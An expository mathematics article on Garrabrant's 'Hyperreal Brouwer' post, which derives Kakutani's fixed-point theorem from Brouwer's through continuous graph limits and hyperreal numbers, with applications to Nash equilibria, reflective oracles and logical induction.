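# Scott Garrabrant's "Hyperreal Brouwer": Kakutani's fixed-point theorem derived with infinitesimals

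## The post and the two fixed-point theorems it connects

"Hyperreal Brouwer" is a short post by Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. It concerns fixed points, which are inputs that a function returns unchanged. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point for continuous functions, and Kakutani's theorem guarantees one for certain functions that give a set of outputs instead of a single output. Garrabrant derives Kakutani's theorem from Brouwer's, then shows that one can read Kakutani's theorem as Brouwer's theorem itself by allowing infinitesimals, which are nonzero numbers closer to zero than every positive real number.

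Garrabrant published the post on 6 October 2017, after conversations with Sam Eisenstat. He called it "just math intuitions" that he had found useful for thinking about Kakutani's theorem and about agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners and decision-makers. The AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, reposted it in November 2018 as part of *Fixed Points*, a sequence of about thirty exercises with examples of their use in research. In the sequence, the post comes directly before Garrabrant's *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (29 November 2018). In three of the exercises, the reader works through the first half of the post, in which continuous functions approximate set-valued ones.

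In the discussion that follows the exercises, Garrabrant sorts fixed-point theorems into three families:

- **Topological** theorems, such as Brouwer's and Kakutani's, establish that a fixed point exists without giving a way to find it.
- **Diagonal** theorems, with Lawvere's as the central example, build a fixed point by feeding a function its own code. Given f, let g be the function that takes a program x, runs x on itself, and applies f to the result. Then g(g) = f(g(g)), so g(g) is a fixed point of f.
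- **Iterative** theorems, with Banach's as the central example, reach the fixed point by repetition. Start anywhere, apply −x/2 again and again, and the values close in on 0.

"Hyperreal Brouwer" is about topological theorems. The paradoxes that give it a point come from the diagonal family.

### Brouwer's theorem

Brouwer's theorem states that every continuous function from a nonempty compact convex set to itself has a fixed point. In ordinary n-dimensional space, a compact convex set is a closed and bounded set that contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Closed intervals, solid discs and solid cubes are examples.

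In one dimension, a picture nearly proves Brouwer's theorem. The graph of a continuous function f from [0,1] to itself lies inside the unit square, and a fixed point is a place where the graph meets the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right, since height equals horizontal position there. The graph starts on or above the diagonal, because no output is less than 0, and ends on or below it, because no output is more than 1. Since the graph is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. The intermediate value theorem makes this exact when applied to f(x) − x, which is at least 0 at the left end and at most 0 at the right.

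The picture does not extend to a proof in two dimensions. As Nachbar (2022) explains in *Fixed Point Theorems*, the graph of a function from the square to itself is a two-dimensional surface inside a four-dimensional cube, and the counterpart of the diagonal is also two-dimensional. A plane does not cut a four-dimensional cube in half, just as a line does not cut an ordinary cube in half, so the picture does not rule out that the surface winds around the plane without touching it. Proving that they must meet usually involves Sperner's lemma, a counting argument about coloured triangles and their higher-dimensional relatives.

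The hypotheses all matter. The function f(x) = x/2 is continuous and maps the open interval (0,1) into itself, but x/2 = x only at x = 0, which the open interval excludes and the closed interval [0,1] includes. Boundedness is needed because x + 1/2 moves every point of the real line. For convexity, Nachbar gives the example of a disc with a hole cut from its centre, where rotating by half a turn moves every point.

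Continuity is the hypothesis that tends to fail in practice. Nachbar's example is a function on [0,1] that equals 1 below 1/2 and 0 from 1/2 onwards. It has no fixed point because its graph jumps over the diagonal. Jumps of this kind occur in game theory.

### Matching Pennies and Kakutani's theorem

In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar from the second if the choices match and loses a dollar if they differ. No pair of definite choices is stable, because whoever has lost would rather have chosen the other side. So let the players randomise. Say the first plays heads with probability p and the second with probability q. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, writes the first player's chance of winning as

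pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − q + p(2q − 1).

The first player's best response depends on the sign of 2q − 1. If q is below 1/2, raising p lowers the first player's chance of winning, so the best response is p = 0, which means always playing tails. If q is above 1/2, the best response is p = 1. At q = 1/2 the term in p vanishes, so the first player wins half the time whatever p is, and every p from 0 to 1 is a best response. The second player wants the coins to differ, so the best response is q = 1 when p is below 1/2, q = 0 when p is above 1/2, and any q from 0 to 1 when p = 1/2.

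The best response is therefore a set-valued function, which assigns each input a set of outputs instead of a single one. A fixed point of such a function is a point that belongs to its own image. Garrabrant's running example is the second player's best response, rescaled to the interval from −1 to 1. It sends negative numbers to 1, positive numbers to −1, and 0 to the entire interval.

One can see what makes these functions manageable by repairing Nachbar's jumping function. The graph of a set-valued function is the set of all pairs (x, y) in which y is an output of the function at x. The jumping function takes only the value 0 at x = 1/2, but just to the left of 1/2 its graph runs along height 1, towards a point (1/2, 1) that it does not contain. The graph is therefore not closed, since a closed set contains every point that a sequence of its members converges to. Adding the missing point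 closes the graph and makes the value at 1/2 the two-element set {0, 1}. There is still no fixed point, because 1/2 is neither 0 nor 1. The value at 1/2 also has to be convex, so it must include the whole segment between 0 and 1. With the segment filled in, 1/2 belongs to its own image, and the repaired function is the second player's best response.

A Kakutani function is a set-valued function whose graph is closed and whose value at every point is nonempty and convex. Kakutani's theorem states that every Kakutani function from a nonempty compact convex set to itself has a fixed point. Kakutani (1941), in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, calls the closed-graph condition upper semi-continuity and notes that Brouwer's theorem is the special case in which every value is a single point. He developed the theorem for game theory and used it to give simpler proofs of results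 by John von Neumann, including the minimax theorem for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

Nine years later, Nash (1950) extended the theorem's use to games with any number of players in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, which is little more than a page long. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player, possibly randomised, such that every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Nash treats a list of strategies, one per player, as a single point. These points form a compact convex set because each player's strategies are lists of probabilities that add up to 1. To each point he assigns the set of all lists in which every player responds optimally to that point. This set of best responses is nonempty, since with finitely many actions some action is always best, and convex, since a random mixture of two best responses does equally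 well. The graph of the assignment is closed because payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, so a limit of best responses is a best response to the limit. Kakutani's theorem then gives a point that belongs to its own assigned set, and this point is a Nash equilibrium because each player's strategy in it is a best response to the others'.

For Matching Pennies, one can find the fixed point by hand. If q were below 1/2, the first player's best response would be p = 0, and the second player's best response to that would be q = 1, a contradiction. If q were above 1/2, the best responses would be p = 1 and then q = 0, also a contradiction. So q must be 1/2, which is a best response for the second player only if p is also 1/2.

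Reid and Cao (2023), in *Fixed Points and Games*, point out that Brouwer's theorem does not apply directly to best responses, because a player may have many of them. The theorem can still prove Nash's result through a somewhat contrived construction. Reid and Cao shift each player's probabilities part of the way towards actions that do better than the current mixture, by an amount that grows with the advantage. Suppose the first player in Matching Pennies mixes evenly against an opponent who plays heads three-quarters of the time. Their rule moves the first player's probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3, whereas the best response is to play heads every time. The rule is continuous, and its fixed points are equilibria. Nash could also have used Brouwer's theorem; in a footnote he credits David Gale with suggesting that Kakutani's theorem would simplify the proof.

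Kakutani's own proof already derived his theorem from Brouwer's, by applying Brouwer's theorem to continuous approximations. Garrabrant's 2017 post adds a way of seeing the set-valued function as a continuous one whose steepest part is infinitesimally narrow.

### Programs that predict themselves

MIRI's researchers came to these theorems through a problem about prediction. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes two programs playing Matching Pennies with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of each other's source code. Both are deterministic, so each definitely plays heads or definitely plays tails. If each could also predict the other, there would be a contradiction, because whichever program was due to lose would predict the loss and switch. A program can't rely on running its opponent's code, because if both do this, neither ever finishes. A halting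 oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program eventually stops, does not help, because it cannot in general predict programs that themselves consult a halting oracle.

A single program is enough to produce the difficulty. Suppose it takes a prediction of its own output, 0 or 1, and returns the opposite. In this diagonal construction, no prediction of 0 or 1 can be right, because swapping 0 and 1 leaves neither fixed.

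A consistent prediction becomes possible if predictions can be probabilities. If the prediction x is the probability that the program returns 1, a program that inverts the prediction returns 1 with probability 1 − x, which equals x at x = 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues work with a harder version, in which the program can query only whether its probability of returning 1 is above or below 1/2. The correct answer then jumps at 1/2, as the second player's best response does, and the remedy is again to allow any answer at the threshold, including a random one. If the answer is a fair coin flip, the program returns 1 half the time, so the prediction is consistent. Fallenstein and colleagues call a device that answers all such queries a reflective oracle, and they prove that agents who use one to choose their actions play Nash equilibria against each other.

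According to Garrabrant's summary in the *Fixed Points* sequence, MIRI's work uses Kakutani's theorem to construct reflective oracles and probabilistic truth predicates. A probabilistic truth predicate is a symbol in a formal language that represents, to within an arbitrarily small error, the probabilities assigned to that language's own sentences. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* recounts that Paul Christiano brought the idea of obtaining one from a fixed-point theorem to a week-long MIRI workshop. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) still uses Kakutani's theorem, in a version for infinite-dimensional spaces, to prove that reflective oracles exist.

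According to the same summary, Brouwer's theorem is used for logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical sentences the way a market sets prices. *Logical Induction* (2016) defines a price adjustment that moves a sentence's price towards 1 dollar if a given trader would buy at the current price, and towards 0 if the trader would sell. At a fixed point, the trader buys only at 1 dollar and sells only at 0, so it cannot profit however the sentences turn out. The trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, so no set-valued function is needed.

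Garrabrant adds that all of these applications inherit the "philosophical baggage" of topological fixed points. The theorems are non-constructive. For example, a continuous function with f(0) above 0 and f(1) below 1 must have a fixed point in between, but the theorem does not give its location. There may also be several fixed points, with no principled way to choose among them. Nash equilibria have the same problems and are also computationally hard to find.

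One of Garrabrant's exercises asks for a case in which no rule for choosing a fixed point can be continuous. A simple example is the family of functions f_t on [0,1], for t between 0 and 1, where f_t adds t − 1/2 to its input and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Changing t changes each output by at most the same amount, so the functions vary continuously with t. But the only fixed point is 0 when t is below 1/2 and 1 when t is above 1/2, so any rule must jump at t = 1/2, where every point of the interval is fixed. The map from t to the set of fixed points of f_t is itself a Kakutani function, and it has the same shape as the first player's best response in Matching Pennies.

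## Set-valued functions as limits of continuous ones

Garrabrant usually pictures a Kakutani function as a limit of continuous functions. He approximates his running example f, the rescaled best response that drops from 1 to −1 at 0, with the functions

f_n(x) = min(max(−nx, −1), 1),

which follow the line −nx and cut it off at heights 1 and −1. The graph of f_n runs flat at height 1 until x = −1/n, drops along a ramp of slope −n, and runs flat at height −1 from x = 1/n onwards. For example, f_10(0.05) = −0.5, while f_20(0.05) = −1, and the value at 0.05 stays at −1 for every larger n.

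Taking the limit separately at each input loses the vertical part of the graph. Every positive x eventually lies to the right of the ramp, so f_n(x) settles at −1. Likewise, f_n(x) settles at 1 for every negative x. But f_n(0) = 0 for every n, so the limit at 0 is 0, whereas f(0) is the whole interval.

The vertical segment appears when one compares whole graphs instead. The Hausdorff distance between two compact sets is the largest distance from a point of either set to the nearest point of the other. The point of the ramp at height y has input −y/n, so it lies |y|/n from the point (0, y) on the vertical segment. Every point of the ramp is therefore within 1/n of the segment, and every point of the segment is within 1/n of the ramp. The only other parts of the graphs that differ are the flat pieces of f over the inputs where f_n is on its ramp, and these lie within 1/n of the ramp's ends.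 The Hausdorff distance between the graphs is therefore at most 1/n, which tends to 0 as n grows.

A continuous graph limit is a set-valued function whose graph is closed and is the Hausdorff limit of the graphs of continuous functions. The term in Garrabrant's exercises is "continuous Hausdorff limit".

### Fixed points of the limit

Theorem 1 of the post (also exercise 11) states that every continuous graph limit f from a compact convex set K to itself has a fixed point. The graph of such an f is the limit of the graphs of continuous functions f_n from K to itself.

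1. By Brouwer's theorem, each f_n has a fixed point x_n. The point (x_n, x_n) then lies on the graph of f_n.
2. Since K is closed and bounded, some subsequence of the x_n converges to a point x of K. This is the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem.
3. The graph of f contains a point (a_n, b_n) no further from (x_n, x_n) than the Hausdorff distance between the two graphs. That distance shrinks to 0, so along the subsequence (a_n, b_n) converges to (x, x) as well.
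4. The graph of f is closed, so it contains (x, x). In other words, x belongs to f(x).

In the running example, the only fixed point of every f_n is 0, so the example doesn't show how fixed points can change with n. If the jump is moved to 1/2, so that the ramp follows −n(x − 1/2), the fixed point of the nth function is n/(2n + 2), which is 0.45 for n = 9 and 0.495 for n = 99. These points converge to 1/2, which is a fixed point of the set-valued function because its set of values there is [−1,1], which contains 1/2.

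The fixed point that the argument finds can depend on the approximating functions. For example, every point of [−1,1] is a fixed point of the identity function. For any c in the interval, the functions x + (c − x)/n converge to the identity, and each has c as its only fixed point. The proof can therefore lead to any point in the interval.

Step 4 depends on the graph being closed. If the point (0, 0) is removed from the graph of the running example, the ramps still come arbitrarily close to every remaining point, and every point on the ramps is still close to the remaining graph, but the function no longer has a fixed point. The post explicitly requires a closed graph, while Exercise 11 does so implicitly by defining Hausdorff distance only for compact sets.

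### Every Kakutani function is a limit

Theorem 2, which is also Exercise 12, states that every Kakutani function f from a compact convex set X to a compact convex set Y is a continuous graph limit. The proof has to construct continuous functions whose graphs approach the graph of f, even though very little is known about that graph.

Fix n. Garrabrant covers the graph of f with finitely many open balls of radius 1/n, each of which meets the graph. Write the centre of the ith ball as (a_i, b_i), with a_i in X and b_i in Y. He requires the inputs a_i to be distinct. Each ball then gets a weight at each point x of X:

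w_i(x) = 1/|x − a_i| − n if x is within 1/n of a_i, and 0 otherwise.

The value f_n(x) is the average of the outputs b_i with these weights. At a centre a_i the formula would divide by 0, so all the weight goes to that centre's ball, which gives f_n(a_i) = b_i. Averages of points of Y stay in Y because Y is convex.

For example, let n = 10 and suppose that one centre has input 0 and output 0.5, another has input 0.08 and output 0.43, and no others are close enough to have any weight. At x = 0.02 the distances are 0.02 and 0.06, so the weights are 50 − 10 = 40 and 16.67 − 10 = 6.67. Their ratio is 6 to 1, so f_10(0.02) = 0.49. At x = 0.001 the nearer centre has 99.7% of the weight.

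Such a covering exists whenever X has more than one point, though the post does not spell this out. Since the graph is compact, finitely many balls of radius 1/(2n) centred on the graph cover it. Some of these centres may share an input, so we shift the inputs within X by less than 1/(2n) until they are all different. This is possible because a convex set with more than one point has other points arbitrarily close to each of its points. We then double the radius to 1/n, so that each new ball contains the old one and the new balls still cover the graph and meet it.

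The function f_n is continuous. Every x in X has at least one output y, and some ball contains (x, y), so at least one weight is positive and the average is defined. Each weight falls to 0 at distance 1/n, since 1/(1/n) − n = 0, so f_n does not jump when x leaves a ball. As x approaches a centre a_i, the weight w_i grows without bound. The other weights stay bounded because the other inputs are a positive distance away, so the average approaches b_i. If two centres shared an input but had different outputs, both weights would grow without bound there, and f_n could not take both outputs.

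One half of the Hausdorff estimate now follows. Every point of the graph of f lies in some ball whose centre is on the graph of f_n, so every point of the graph of f is within 1/n of the graph of f_n.

The other half has to exclude limit points of the graphs of the f_n that are not on the graph of f. Suppose the graphs of infinitely many f_n contained points at least some fixed positive distance from the graph of f. A subsequence of those points would converge to some (x, y) with y outside f(x).

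Let 2d be the distance from y to f(x), and let T be the set of all points of Y within d of f(x). T is convex because f(x) is. For all x′ close enough to x, f(x′) lies entirely in T. Otherwise there would be inputs converging to x with outputs outside T, and a subsequence of those outputs would converge to a point at least d from f(x). But that point would also have to lie in f(x), because the graph of f is closed.

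So near x, f_n averages outputs that are close to members of T. An average of members of T is in T, so the values of f_n stay away from y. This contradicts the assumption that points on the graphs converge to (x, y).

The last step fails without convexity. Nachbar's function, for example, jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/2 and has the value {0, 1} there. For y = 1/2 the distance to {0, 1} is 1/2, so d = 1/4 and T consists of two separate intervals, [0, 1/4] and [3/4, 1]. Some averages of points in T must land in the gap between these intervals, because a continuous function that goes from near 1 to near 0 takes the value 1/2 on the way.

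"Hyperreal Brouwer" has a small gap at this step. It states that f_n sends every point within ε of x into the convex hull (the smallest convex set containing them) of the outputs of f at points within ε + 1/n of x. This would be correct if every b_i were an output of f at a_i, but the balls only have to meet the graph, so their centres can lie off it. For example, suppose f sends everything to 0 and n = 10. A ball centred at (0, 0.05) meets the graph, and if it is in the covering, f_10(0) = 0.05, which is outside the hull of {0}.

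Requiring the centres to lie on the graph would not prevent them from sharing an input. In the running example, every point of the graph strictly between heights −1 and 1 has input 0, so when n is large, any covering by balls centred on the graph needs several centres with input 0.

The repair is to follow each ball back to the graph. If x′ is within 1/n of a_i, choose a point (p_i, q_i) of the graph inside the ith ball. Then p_i is within 2/n of x′, and q_i is within 1/n of b_i. So f_n(x′) lies within 1/n of an average of outputs of f at points within 2/n of x′. When x′ is close to x and n is large, all those outputs are in T, so f_n(x′) is less than d + 1/n from f(x). Since y is 2d away from f(x), the distance from f_n(x′) to y is more than d − 1/n, which is above d/2 once n exceeds 2/d. The contradiction stands. (The post also asks for "1/n sufficiently large" at this point, where it needs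 n to be large.)

Theorem 2 can fail when X is a single point. If f sends that point to [0,1], the graph of any function from X is also a single point, and no single point is within less than 1/2 of every point in the interval. The proof fails at the step that requires distinct inputs. Beer (1983), in *Approximate selections for upper semicontinuous convex valued multifunctions*, proves an approximation theorem for functions on metric spaces under a matching assumption, that isolated points (those with no other points arbitrarily close) have only one output each. A convex set with more than one point has no isolated points, so Theorem 2 has no other exceptions.

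Kakutani's theorem (exercise 13) now follows. Let f be a Kakutani function from a nonempty compact convex set K to itself. If K has only one point, that point is a fixed point of f. Otherwise, f is a continuous graph limit by Theorem 2, so it has a fixed point by Theorem 1.

### Cellina's theorem and the cubes

Kakutani's theorem needs only half of what Theorem 2 provides. Theorem 1 uses the fact that points on the graph of f_n are close to the graph of f, but not that points on the graph of f are close to the graph of f_n. Arrigo Cellina proved the needed half separately almost fifty years before the post. His *Approximation of set valued functions and fixed point theorems* (1969) shows that for any Kakutani function on a compact set and any ε > 0, there is a continuous function whose graph stays within ε of the Kakutani function's graph. He then shows, by essentially the argument of Theorem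 1, that this one-sided closeness is enough for a fixed point, and obtains Kakutani's theorem as a corollary. His version also covers infinite-dimensional spaces, where Schauder's theorem replaces Brouwer's.

Cellina's construction also uses an average. He first shows that there is a single small radius η such that, for every x, all outputs of f at points within η of x lie close to f(x′) for some x′ near x. He then picks finitely many outputs y_i such that, for every x, at least one y_i is an output of f at a point within η of x. The approximating function averages the y_i with continuous weights, and y_i has positive weight at x only if it is an output of f at a point within η of x. The points averaged at x therefore all lie close to one convex set f(x′), and so does their average. Since the y_i are actual outputs of f, the gap in Garrabrant's estimate does not arise, and the construction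 does not need distinct inputs.

However, the approximation can miss most of the graph. Suppose f sends every point of [−1,1] to the whole of [−1,1], so that its graph is a square. Cellina's construction may then return the constant function 0, since 0 is an allowed output at every point. The graph of this function is a horizontal line, and the point (0, 1) in the square is at distance 1 from it. A two-sided approximation must also come close to every point of the square, as the graph of sin(nx) does when n is large.

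*Kakutani fixed-point theorem*, an entry in a collection of problems for the proof-checking language Lean, gives an informal proof that also takes the one-sided route. The proof covers the set with ε-balls, averages outputs selected over them, applies Brouwer's theorem and lets ε go to 0.

So Kakutani's theorem has a shorter proof than the one in the post. The extra half of Theorem 2 shows that the continuous functions recover the entire graph, including the whole vertical segment, and the hyperreal restatement depends on this. Theorem 2 was not new. *On Strong Approximations of USC Nonconvex-Valued Mappings* (Repovš and Semenov, 2002) recounts that Cellina proved a two-sided theorem for convex domains a year after the one-sided one. For compact convex sets, this two-sided theorem is essentially Theorem 2. A review of Beer's later paper *On a theorem of Cellina for set valued functions* states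 Cellina's theorem for any convex domain, which overlooks the same single-point exception.

In the hint to exercise 12, Garrabrant suggests a different construction for the two-sided result. It starts with the case where X is a unit cube, divided into small cubes of side 2^−n. Each small cube contains an inner cube with half its side length. On the inner cube, f_n should cover the convex hull of all outputs of f on the surrounding small cube, and between inner cubes it should interpolate linearly.

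The exercise's example is the first player's best response in Matching Pennies, which jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2. Here the cubes are intervals of length 2^−n. Two of them touch at 1/2, and f_n takes every value from 0 to 1 on the middle half of each. On intervals that do not contain 1/2, f_n is constant apart from the joins between intervals.

This construction gives both halves of the estimate. Every output of f on a small cube is in that cube's hull, so the sweep on the inner cube comes close to that output. (In higher dimensions, a path that zigzags close to every point of the hull will do.) We must also avoid the "extra limit points" mentioned in the hint, which could come from the hulls or from the joins between neighbouring cubes. The convex set T prevents both, because near a given x it contains all the outputs involved, and therefore also the hulls and the straight lines between them.

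The construction with cubes avoids the problem of distinct inputs because every inner cube has room for as many outputs as the sweep needs. It requires an extra step when X is not a cube. Any compact convex set with more than one point can be continuously and reversibly deformed into a cube of the same dimension, so one can build the approximating functions on the cube and carry them back to X. The construction with balls works for every such X without this step.

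### Limits with non-convex values

Theorem 1 covers more than the Kakutani functions. Garrabrant's example on the square [−1,1]² is the sequence

f_n(x, y) = (cos nx, sin nx),

which ignores y and winds faster and faster around the unit circle as n grows. Pick any input (x, y) and any point of the circle. Once n is at least 4, a stretch of length 2π/n around or beside x fits inside [−1,1], and over that stretch f_n goes all the way round. So f_n hits the chosen point at some input within 2π/n of (x, y). The graphs therefore converge to the graph of the function that sends every point of the square to the whole unit circle. A circle is not convex, since it contains (1, 0) and (−1, 0) but not their midpoint, so this is not a Kakutani function. It still has fixed points, namely all the points of the circle.

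Garrabrant notes that such examples exist only in more than one dimension. The relevant dimension is that of the outputs. Suppose the outputs are real numbers, f(x) contains a and b, and c lies between them. For large n, f_n takes a value near a at one input close to x and a value near b at another. By the intermediate value theorem, f_n equals c at some point on the segment between these inputs, and that point is also close to x. In the limit, (x, c) is on the graph, so f(x) contains c. Since c could be any value between a and b, f(x) is convex. For functions from an interval to itself, the continuous graph limits are therefore exactly the Kakutani functions, provided the interval has more than one point.

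In higher dimensions, the limit's values may not be convex, but they are still connected, meaning that they cannot split into separate closed pieces. Holá (1987), in *On relations approximated by continuous functions*, proves that Hausdorff limits of graphs of continuous functions have nonempty, compact and connected values, under conditions that all compact convex sets satisfy. On the real line, connected and convex sets are the same. Holá and McCoy (2007), in *Relations approximated by continuous functions in the Vietoris topology*, use a related notion of convergence and give a full list of conditions for limits of real-valued functions on much more general domains. One of these conditions is again that the values are connected.

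In two dimensions, a set-valued function with a closed graph and connected values need not be a continuous graph limit. For example, let f send the centre of the unit disc to the entire rim, and every other point x to the point −x/|x| on the opposite side of the rim. The graph is closed and every value is connected. But f has no fixed point, because the centre is not on the rim and every other point is sent to the opposite side of the disc. By Theorem 1, f cannot be a continuous graph limit.

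Some weaker forms of convexity are enough. To measure how far a set is from convex, Repovš and Semenov take averages of the set's points inside a ball and divide the largest distance from such an average to the set by the ball's radius. They call the set paraconvex if this ratio stays below some fixed number less than 1 for every ball. They prove the two-sided approximation theorem for functions with compact paraconvex values on any metric space without isolated points. Together with Theorem 1, this gives a fixed-point theorem for such functions too. The circle is not paraconvex, because slightly larger concentric balls give ratios arbitrarily close to 1, so the limit in Garrabrant's example is outside this wider class as well.

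Garrabrant calls Theorem 1 strictly stronger than Kakutani's theorem but sometimes harder to use, since it may be easier to check that a function is Kakutani than to find continuous functions that approximate it. In Nash's proof, for example, it takes one line to check that best responses form a convex set, and Theorem 2 then guarantees that approximating functions exist, so the proof need not construct them.

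## The same result with hyperreal numbers

In Theorems 1 and 2, a set-valued function is the limit of a sequence of continuous functions. In the second half of the post, Garrabrant treats the entire sequence as one function on the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinitesimals. He warns that this half is informal and will make sense only to readers who know some nonstandard analysis, the theory of such numbers that Abraham Robinson created in the 1960s. The argument is rigorous once the usual definitions are filled in.

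### Ultrafilters, infinitesimals and standard parts

A hyperreal number is an infinite sequence of real numbers, where two sequences are the same number if they agree at almost all positions. An ultrafilter defines "almost all". It is a collection of sets of positions, and a set counts as almost all positions if it is in the collection. No finite set counts. For every set of positions, exactly one of the set and its complement counts. If a set counts, so does every set that contains it, and if two sets count, so does their intersection.

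These rules allow many different ultrafilters. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … equals 0 under ultrafilters where the odd positions count and 1 under those where the even positions count. The usual proof that such ultrafilters exist does not produce an example. It relies on the axiom of choice, although a weaker axiom is enough according to the entry *nonstandard analysis* in nLab, an online mathematics wiki.

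Arithmetic works position by position, and one hyperreal number is less than another if it is less at a counting set of positions. Let ε be the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on. Every term is positive, so ε is greater than 0. For any positive real number r, the term 1/n is below r at all but finitely many positions, so ε is less than r. Therefore ε is an infinitesimal. Its square, ε², is the sequence 1, 1/4, 1/9, and so on, which is a smaller infinitesimal, and 1/ε is the sequence 1, 2, 3, and so on, which is larger than every real number.

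In the same way, a sequence of points of a set X gives a hyperreal point, and ∗X is the set of all such points. If X is compact, every point of ∗X is infinitely close to exactly one ordinary point of X, called its standard part. For example, the standard part of 3 + ε is 3. Fletcher, Hrbacek and colleagues (2017), in *Approaches to Analysis with Infinitesimals Following Robinson, Nelson, and Others*, also call the standard part the shadow. To find it, we enclose X in a cube and divide the cube into finitely many non-overlapping pieces of half the side length. For exactly one piece, the positions of the terms that lie in it form a counting set. We divide that piece in the same way and repeat. The pieces shrink to a single point, which belongs to X because X is closed.

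Garrabrant defines the standard part slightly differently, as the point to which the terms converge along some counting set of positions. For some ultrafilters, such a set does not always exist. For example, let the nth term be 1/(k + 1), where 2^k is the largest power of 2 that divides n, so the sequence begins 1, 1/2, 1, 1/3, 1, 1/2, 1, 1/4. Under some ultrafilter, this sequence is infinitesimal but does not converge along any counting set. The right condition is that every neighbourhood of the standard part contains the terms at some counting set of positions, which may differ between neighbourhoods. The proofs below need only this condition.

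### Exact fixed points

Any sequence of functions f_1, f_2, … from X to itself defines a function ∗f from ∗X to itself, which applies the nth function to the nth term of the input. If two input sequences agree on a counting set, their outputs do too, so it does not matter which sequence represents the input. Garrabrant calls ∗f hyper-continuous if every f_n is continuous, though he is not sure of the usual name. Specialists in nonstandard analysis call a function internal if a sequence of ordinary functions defines it this way, and ∗-continuous if those functions are also continuous. *Abstract Interpretation with Infinitesimals* (2015), a work on program analysis, uses "∗-continuous" for the corresponding notion on ordered sets.

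Garrabrant first claims that every hyper-continuous function from ∗X to itself has a fixed point, where X is a nonempty compact convex set. By Brouwer's theorem, each f_n has a fixed point x_n. Let x be the hyperreal point with terms x_1, x_2, and so on. The nth term of ∗f(x) is f_n(x_n), which equals x_n, so ∗f(x) = x. The two sides agree at every position, so they are exactly equal, not just infinitesimally close.

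This is an instance of the transfer principle, a theorem that carries statements about ordinary numbers over to hyperreal ones. Fletcher and colleagues give the example of sin²x + cos²x = 1, which also holds when x is infinitesimal or infinite. Brouwer's theorem is about all continuous functions, so it requires a version of the principle for a larger hyperreal universe that includes functions. In that version, "every continuous function from X to itself has a fixed point" becomes "every internal ∗-continuous function from ∗X to itself has a fixed point". Garrabrant's claim is therefore the transferred form of Brouwer's theorem, and his short proof carries out the transfer directly.

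The function has to be internal. For example, let a function on the hyperreal interval from −1 to 1 send x to 1 if the standard part of x is at most 0, and to −1 otherwise. It satisfies the usual definition of continuity at every hyperreal point, because moving x by an infinitesimal amount does not change its standard part. Yet it has no fixed point, since it sends 1 to −1 and −1 to 1 and takes no other values. It can switch values without being discontinuous at any point because there is no largest infinitesimal and no smallest positive number that is not infinitesimal. The function is not internal, because no sequence of ordinary functions defines it. *Abstract Interpretation with Infinitesimals* proves a similar fixed-point result for its ∗-continuous functions and also notes that it is crucial for the function to be internal.

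### Back to set-valued functions

The standard part of a hyper-continuous function ∗f is a set-valued function f on ordinary points. The set f(x) contains y if there is a hyperreal point x′ infinitely close to x such that ∗f(x′) is infinitely close to y. Garrabrant's second claim is that the continuous graph limits are exactly the standard parts of hyper-continuous functions.

Theorem 1 follows directly from this claim. A continuous graph limit f from a compact convex set to itself is the standard part of some ∗f, which has an exact fixed point x. Since ∗f(x) = x, the standard part of x belongs to its own image under f.

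The earlier proof used the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem to choose a convergent subsequence of fixed points, and the hyperreal proof uses an ultrafilter instead. For example, let c_n be −1 when n is odd and 1 when n is even. The functions x + (c_n − x)/n converge to the identity on [−1,1], and the only fixed point of the nth function is c_n. The earlier proof would require choosing a convergent subsequence, such as the terms at odd positions. The hyperreal fixed point equals −1 if the ultrafilter contains the set of odd positions, and 1 if it contains the set of even positions. Fixing an ultrafilter settles such choices in advance for every bounded sequence.

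To prove the second claim, Garrabrant says only to use the same sequence of functions. This works if f is a continuous graph limit and the f_n are continuous functions whose graphs converge to the graph of f. For each point (x, y) on the graph of f, choose the nearest point (x_n, y_n) on the graph of f_n. These points converge to (x, y), so the x_n form a hyperreal point with standard part x, and ∗f sends it to one with standard part y. Conversely, suppose that ∗f sends a hyperreal point with terms x_n and standard part x to one with terms y_n and standard part y. The distance from (x_n, y_n) to the graph of f tends to 0, so the graph of f has points arbitrarily close to (x, y). Since the graph is closed, it contains (x, y).

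Starting from a hyper-continuous function takes more work, because the graphs of its components need not converge. Suppose f_n is the steep ramp when n is odd and the constant 0 when n is even. The standard part is then the running example if the odd positions count, and the constant 0 if the even positions count. Either way, the standard part is a continuous graph limit, but only a subsequence of the graphs of the f_n converges to it.

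The general argument shows that the graph of the standard part f is the ultrafilter limit of the graphs of the f_n. That is, for every r > 0, the graph of f_n is within Hausdorff distance r of the graph of f at a counting set of positions.

- **Every point of the graph of f is close to the graph of f_n.** The graph of f is compact, so finitely many balls of radius r/2 centred on it cover it. Each centre is the standard part of a hyperreal point on the graph of ∗f, so the graph of f_n passes within r/2 of that centre at a counting set of positions. The overlap of these finitely many sets also counts, and at the positions in it, every point of the graph of f is within r of the graph of f_n.
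- **Every point of the graph of f_n is close to the graph of f.** Suppose instead that, at a counting set of positions, the graph of f_n had a point at least r away from the graph of f. Together these points would form a hyperreal point on the graph of ∗f, and its standard part would also be at least r away from the graph of f. But that standard part lies on the graph of f by definition. So the positions with such a point do not count, and the remaining positions do.

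Every counting set is infinite, so we can pick positions n_1 < n_2 < n_3 < … such that the graph of the kth chosen function is within 1/k of the graph of f. These functions form an ordinary sequence whose graphs converge to the graph of f, so f is a continuous graph limit.

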